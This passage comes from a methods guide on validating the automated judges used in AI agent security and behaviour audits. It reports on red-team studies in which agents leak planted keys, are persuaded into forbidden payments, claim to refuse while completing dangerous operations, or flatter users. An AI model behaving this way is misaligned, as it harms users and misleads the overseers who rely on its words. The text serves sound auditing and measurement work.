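A more serious objection is that the errors cancel only at one warning rate. Misses come from runs with a warning and false alarms from runs without one, so a change in the mix changes the balance between them. In the sample, the judge's sensitivity was 85% (17 of 20) and its specificity was 98.3% (169 of 172). If both stay the same across the benchmark's four kinds of task, the correction gives:

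| Task given to the agent | Reported warning rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Run the tests | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| Add a feature | 1.5% | Below zero |
| Fix a bug | 1.3% | Below zero |

The judge's errors nearly cancel for running tests, where the reported rate is close to the sample's 10.4%. For setting up a project, the reported rate is probably about five points too low. That estimate is rough, because a sensitivity based on 20 warnings could be from 62% to 97%, which would put the corrected rate between 35% and 55%. In the last two rows, the reported rate is lower than the judge's false alarms alone would produce, so its verdicts are no evidence that the agents gave any warnings during those tasks.

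Plausible errors by the judge don't change the finding that agents warn users far more often while setting up a project than while fixing bugs, because the difference of more than 30 points is much larger than those errors. Auditors can often rely on a large difference between groups even when they can't rely on the individual rates, provided that the oracle is about equally accurate in each group.

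### Comparing the error rate with the effect

An oracle error rate of 2% is negligible if the audit's headline rate is 40%, but not if it is 3%. In *LITMUS*, Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison for one of their main findings, that an agent's words and actions often diverge. One automated judge labels whether the agent claims in its final reply to have completed a dangerous request. A separate judge, running on the same language model as the first, labels whether the operation took place. The two labels differed in 7.98% to 9.97% of cases, depending on which of six models ran the agent.

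Human annotators then checked 351 cases from three of the six. They found seven wrong action labels (1.99%) and 14 wrong reply labels (3.99%). Zhang and colleagues argue that mislabelled actions cannot account for the divergence, because 1.99% is far below 7.98%.

That is a fair argument about the action labels alone, but the divergence rate depends on both labels. If either label is wrong, a case where words and actions match will look like a divergence. If both are wrong, the errors cancel and the case still looks like a match. The number of cases with exactly one wrong label therefore depends on how far the seven and the 14 overlap. If such errors are equally common whether or not words and actions really diverged, the correction gives these results:

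| Overlap between the two kinds of error | Cases with exactly one wrong label | Corrected divergence rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven wrong action labels fall on cases with a wrong reply label | 7 of 351 (2.0%) | 6.2% to 8.3% |
| No overlap | 21 of 351 (6.0%) | 2.3% to 4.5% |

Some divergence remains in both rows, but labelling errors account for more than half of the reported effect in the second row. Sampling error widens the range further. The exact upper limit for 21 cases in 351 is 9.0%, above the lowest reported divergence rate.

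The frequency of the most worrying kind of divergence, in which an agent refuses in words but completes the operation, is also the least certain. Such cases made up only 2.87% to 4.84% of the total, and the error rate for reply labels was 3.99%. Wrongly labeling the reply in an ordinary successful attack as a refusal would produce the same pattern. Individual logs can still prove that such refusals happen, but the validation doesn't establish how often.

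Zhang and colleagues could settle most of this without collecting new labels. Their annotators labelled both the reply and the action in all 351 cases, so counting how often those two labels differ would give a divergence rate that doesn't depend on the automated judges. For the other three models, people could read just the cases the judges marked as divergent, about ten per run of 117, and a random sample of the rest.

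## Reporting a small sample backed by evidence

A small audit can prove that an agent is able to break a rule without showing how often it does. If the tester's server logs a request carrying the planted key, and the records tie that request to one episode, then the agent has leaked the key at least once. Anyone with the records can check this existence claim, and no number of clean episodes would refute it. A rate claim, such as "the agent leaks the key in 15% of episodes", also requires a defined population of episodes and a rule for choosing which ones to run.

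Suppose an audit confirms leaks in three of 20 episodes, a rate of 15%. Those leaks are real however the auditors chose the attacks. If they drew the 20 attacks at random from a long list, the exact 95% interval for the list's leak rate is 3.2% to 37.9%. If they picked attacks they expected to work, the 15% describes only those 20 episodes.

An existence claim still needs records showing that the agent caused the event, which is why the tester empties the log before each episode. Auditors must also keep these records, because the agent may behave differently on a rerun. The oracle's kappa hardly matters for such a claim, since even a poor oracle can flag a real leak that people then confirm in the log.

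Large audits can have the same weakness. For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money to forbidden recipients, then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models. At the three policy levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, 140 of 76,842 runs ended with a forbidden payment. The recorded tool calls are good evidence that each payment happened, but the 0.18% rate is much less reliable because all 140 came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at those levels, and a single session produced 67 of them.

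Uchibeke also replayed attacks with a program that checked each payment against the policy before it went through. No forbidden payments occurred in 69,297 runs. Treating every run as independent gives an upper limit of 0.0043% on the rate of forbidden payments. Uchibeke instead reports a limit based on sessions, 0.38%, which is nearly 90 times higher. This is the right choice because many runs repeat attacks by the same person.

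A correct verdict can also lack evidence. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) asked database agents to find the cause of faults and scored each answer separately from the evidence the agent had inspected. Averaged across seven models, 18% of the correct answers came from agents that had looked at less than half of the supporting evidence. Auditors can make the same distinction by reporting how many episodes the oracle flagged and how many of those have a record that others can inspect.

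### What a report must state

Medical researchers have published two checklists that cover most of what an oracle check should report. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), from 2011, have 15 items and suit comparisons between raters of equal standing. The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) suit comparisons between a test and a reference. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) gives the current list of 30 items.

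An oracle check usually needs both, because it compares human raters with each other and then compares the oracle with their final labels. In STARD's terms, the oracle is the index test, the final human label is the reference standard, and a violation is the target condition.

The numbers in the last two columns are the checklist items that cover each point:

| What to state | Why readers need it | GRRAS | STARD |
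|---|---|---|---|
| All four counts | They can work out every other measure and see which errors occurred | 15, partly | 23 |
| Source and selection of cases | Selection determines which episodes the result describes | 3, 7 | 6–9 |
| Planned sample size and later changes | Auditors could have stopped when the result looked good | 6 | 18, 28, 29 |
| What raters saw and what auditors hid | A visible verdict or shared gap in the evidence can create agreement | 8, 9 | 13b |
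| Who the raters were | Project members may favour the oracle's rule, and novices may miss encoded leaks | 4, 12 | 10b, partly |
| Exact interval for each class | Good results on a common class can hide uncertainty about a rare one | 13 | 24 |
| Clustering | Three runs of one attack are weaker evidence than three attacks | 6 and 11, partly | None |
| Exclusions and "cannot tell" labels | Dropping unclear cases raises agreement | 11, partly | 15, 16, 19 |
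| Every disagreement, with the original labels | Readers can judge for themselves who was right | 15, partly | 23, counts only |
| The oracle's version and settings | The result may not hold for another version | 2 | 10a |
| Preserved evidence for each case | Other people can check the labels | 15, partly | None |

(A published GRRAS table by Oster and colleagues, discussed below, numbers the items one higher from the seventh onward.)

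The four counts are the easiest item to report, yet researchers still omit them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of programs that detect breathing problems, found that many studies gave too few figures to reconstruct these counts. For disagreements, auditors should report the labels as they were before anyone re-examined the cases. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems of "discrepant resolution", in which researchers re-examine only the cases where the test and the reference disagree.

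STARD also has items that auditors might not think of. Item 13a covers whether the people running the test knew the reference results. For an oracle, this means whether its builders had seen the human labels while tuning it. Item 21b covers which other conditions were present in patients without the target condition, which in an audit corresponds to how many of the clean episodes were near misses.

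Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, used the GRRAS checklist to describe how they chose 240 biopsies for a test of pathologists. Three experts first labelled each biopsy independently, then settled their differences. Oster and colleagues found the checklist very useful but suggested adding a description of where the cases came from and an account of how the researchers established the correct diagnosis. Reports of oracle checks need both, especially when people built some of the cases themselves.

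Neither checklist was designed for agents, and updates will only partly help. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) describe a version of STARD with 18 new or modified items, including details of the data and the AI system under test. A team is also revising GRRAS, but Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) say in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* that the literature review for that revision will exclude data on the reliability of automated systems.

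A completed checklist doesn't show that a study was well designed. The EQUATOR Network, in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*, warns against using STARD to judge the quality of a study's design. An auditor could tick every item and still have given the raters and the oracle the same truncated log. Publishing a checklist also doesn't ensure people follow it. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first STARD list appeared in 2003, papers covered only 1.4 more items on average.

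Auditors will get more from these lists if they read them before collecting labels. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* points out that agreement studies are usually side projects within larger studies, so their design can suffer. Most oracle checks are also side projects and carry the same risk. For example, auditors can't report which rater labelled which episode if nobody recorded it.

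### Rewriting "kappa = 1.0"

The sentence "The oracle was validated against blind human ratings (kappa = 1.0)" leaves out how many cases were rated, which could be four or 4,000, and how the auditors chose them.

Suppose the sentence refers to 36 cases from the 500-episode audit in the previous section, with 18 drawn at random from the flagged episodes and 18 from the cleared ones. An accurate version would be:

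> The oracle matched the final blind human label on all 18 randomly chosen flagged episodes and all 18 cleared ones, but up to 18.5% of either kind of verdict could still be wrong (exact 95% limits).

If there is room for a paragraph and a table, the auditors can report much more. The details here are invented:

> The audit ran 500 episodes, each with a different attack. The oracle (version 1.4, frozen before the audit) flagged 60. Following a written plan, the auditors drew 18 flagged and 18 cleared episodes at random, none of which they had used to tune the oracle. Two security engineers, one from outside the project, labelled each full episode without seeing the oracle's verdict, the active defence or each other's labels. They agreed on 35 episodes and settled their disagreement on episode 212 before anyone revealed the verdicts. The auditors excluded no episodes, and neither engineer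 chose "cannot tell". The oracle matched all 36 final labels. But as many as nine of the 60 flags could be wrong, and the oracle could have missed about 80 violations among the 440 episodes it cleared. The public archive contains the records, both engineers' labels and their reasons for all 36 episodes.

| | Human: violation | Human: no violation | Correct verdicts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
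| Oracle flagged | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 | 81.5% to 100% |
| Oracle cleared | 0 | 18 | 18 of 18 | 81.5% to 100% |

These intervals bound the share of the oracle's verdicts that are correct, not its sensitivity or specificity. If all 60 flags are right but the oracle missed 80 violations, it caught only 60 of 140, a sensitivity of about 43%. If the auditors had drawn 36 episodes at random from an audit where violations were common, and 18 were violations, the lower limit for sensitivity would be 81.5%. Both designs produce the same four counts, so readers need to know how the auditors chose the cases to interpret the table.

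The auditors should report the leaks they found separately from the estimated leak rate: "For each of the 18 flagged episodes in the sample, the archive contains a logged request that carried the planted key." If that is true, the audit has shown 18 leaks, however uncertain the rate is.

### When to leave out kappa

The rewritten report leaves out kappa without losing any information. When the oracle matches every label and both labels occur, kappa is 1.0 regardless of sample size, so "36 of 36" is more informative.

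Some medical researchers think kappa should be reported less often. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* that clinicians want to know how likely another observer is to give the same answer, which kappa doesn't measure. In *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, Biswas advises against using kappa or overall agreement to evaluate a medical test with a yes-or-no result.

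Auditors should omit kappa if it is undefined, if one class has only a few cases, or if they make only an existence claim. They can still report it for agreement between two human raters, with the counts beside it. If a journal or client requires a kappa for the oracle, they can put it after the table.

### Three disclosures and what they allow a reader to conclude

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited 8,830 chat responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please the user, with a Gemini model as the judge. To check the judge, five people rated 73 responses, chosen to favour those on which its repeated votes had varied. The human consensus was that nine were sycophantic. The judge flagged six of those nine and none of the others.

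Keough reports a kappa of 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.00, and an accuracy of 95.9%. A judge that never flagged anything would have been 87.7% accurate. Because Keough also gives the counts, a reader can work out that the judge's miss rate could be from about 7% to 70%, while its false alarm rate on responses like these is probably below 6%.

The paper's first version also gave a kappa of 0.71 for agreement among the raters. Keough could not reproduce that figure and withdrew it. It seems to have come from an early draft that used only 18 responses and left out a rater who had agreed with nobody. Keough replaced it with an average of 0.58 across nine of the ten pairs of raters. In the tenth pair, one rater gave all 18 shared responses the same label, and Keough calls that pair's kappa undefined. If the other rater used both labels, that kappa is zero, and the average across all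 ten pairs is 0.52. On the five-point severity scale, the raters' average kappa was only 0.21.

Keough was one of the five raters, and three others were family members. They did not know which model had written each response, but they weren't blind to the study's hypotheses in the way an independent panel would be. The software could switch to another judge when it reached a usage limit, and Keough did not log which model judged each response. The check shows that the judge's positive verdicts roughly match one small group's view of sycophancy, but it provides little support for the severity scores, on which most of the paper's findings rest. Readers would have trusted the 0.71 without these disclosures, even though disclosing them makes the study look weaker.

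For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke registered a plan for people to label about 300 runs, to show how well two language-model judges agreed with humans. The paper discloses that the labelling was unfinished when Uchibeke froze the data.

The lack of human labels does little to weaken the count of 140 forbidden payments, because ordinary code produced it by comparing each recorded payment with a list of allowed recipients. One judge found 99.1% of the unauthorised payments that the code had confirmed, but the other found only 64.4%. Their kappa with each other was 0.772 overall but 0.167 at one policy level. The payment counts are therefore much more reliable than any analysis that uses the judges' verdicts. Human labels might also have helped show whether an attacker had manipulated the agent into a payment that the policy allowed, which the code can't determine.

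Uchibeke also discloses having founded the company that develops the payment check. This connection is a good reason for outsiders to recompute the results, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) is about work rather than security. Two language models rated 18,796 job tasks on a four-level scale of how far an AI agent could take them over. The registered plan was for three people to each rate the same 1,500 tasks. To save time and money, a group led by Jiménez Londoño, with student helpers, rated 300 tasks instead, without seeing the models' answers. According to the paper, the change was made before anyone opened the main results, so the results are less likely to have influenced the decision.

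The human ratings matched the models' combined rating exactly on 71% of tasks. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.85. Nobody recorded which person rated which task, so no one can calculate how well the humans agreed with each other. The models are doing about as well as a person could if two people would match on 70% of tasks, but much worse if two people would match on 95%. A reader can conclude that the models broadly follow the scale as an author's group understood it, but not whether they follow it as well as a person could.

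The study also shows that a good kappa doesn't validate a headline rate. The two models had similar weighted kappas with the human ratings, 0.85 and 0.79. But the estimated share of the world's working time that agents could at least partly take over was 35.3% using one model's ratings and 51.4% using the other's.

### Releasing evidence that contains secrets or working attacks

Convincing evidence may be dangerous to publish. A log can contain a customer's data or a working password, and a transcript can contain an attack that still works.

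Secrets are easy to handle if the auditors plan ahead and use made-up keys and customers, because they can then publish the whole record. If a real password gets into the log, its owner should cancel it before release, and the auditors should replace it with the same placeholder everywhere so that readers can still follow it from the file to the outgoing request. Someone also has to read the records before release, because a text search would miss an encoded or split password.

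Records of working attacks are harder to publish safely, because removing the attack text also removes the evidence of what caused the violation. If the developer can fix the flaw, the auditors can report it privately and publish the full record after the fix. If no fix is likely, they can publish the tool calls and the resulting state, withhold the attack, and let an independent reviewer inspect the complete files. The public then has to trust that reviewer, so the auditors should name the reviewer in the report and describe what was checked.

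Auditors can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the complete archive that changes if anyone alters a file. A later reviewer can use it to confirm that the files haven't changed since publication, but not that the records were accurate. Auditors should avoid publishing a hash of a short password by itself, because an attacker can hash millions of guesses and look for a match.

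Uchibeke released the attack transcripts, the recorded tool calls and the scoring code, but not the software that ran the contest, the judges' prompts or the signing keys. Uchibeke argues that a ready-made attack system is riskier to release than the attacks alone. The release also omits seven submissions with personal information and one model's transcripts, which the developer's terms did not allow Uchibeke to publish. Uchibeke says the count of forbidden payments can still be reproduced exactly from the public data.

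The paper also lists which results outsiders can recompute, a practice worth copying in other audits. But the list contradicts itself, since one passage says that recomputing the agreement between the two judges requires private data, and another includes it among the results anyone can check. Auditors can catch such mistakes by asking someone outside the project to reproduce every number in the report from the public files.
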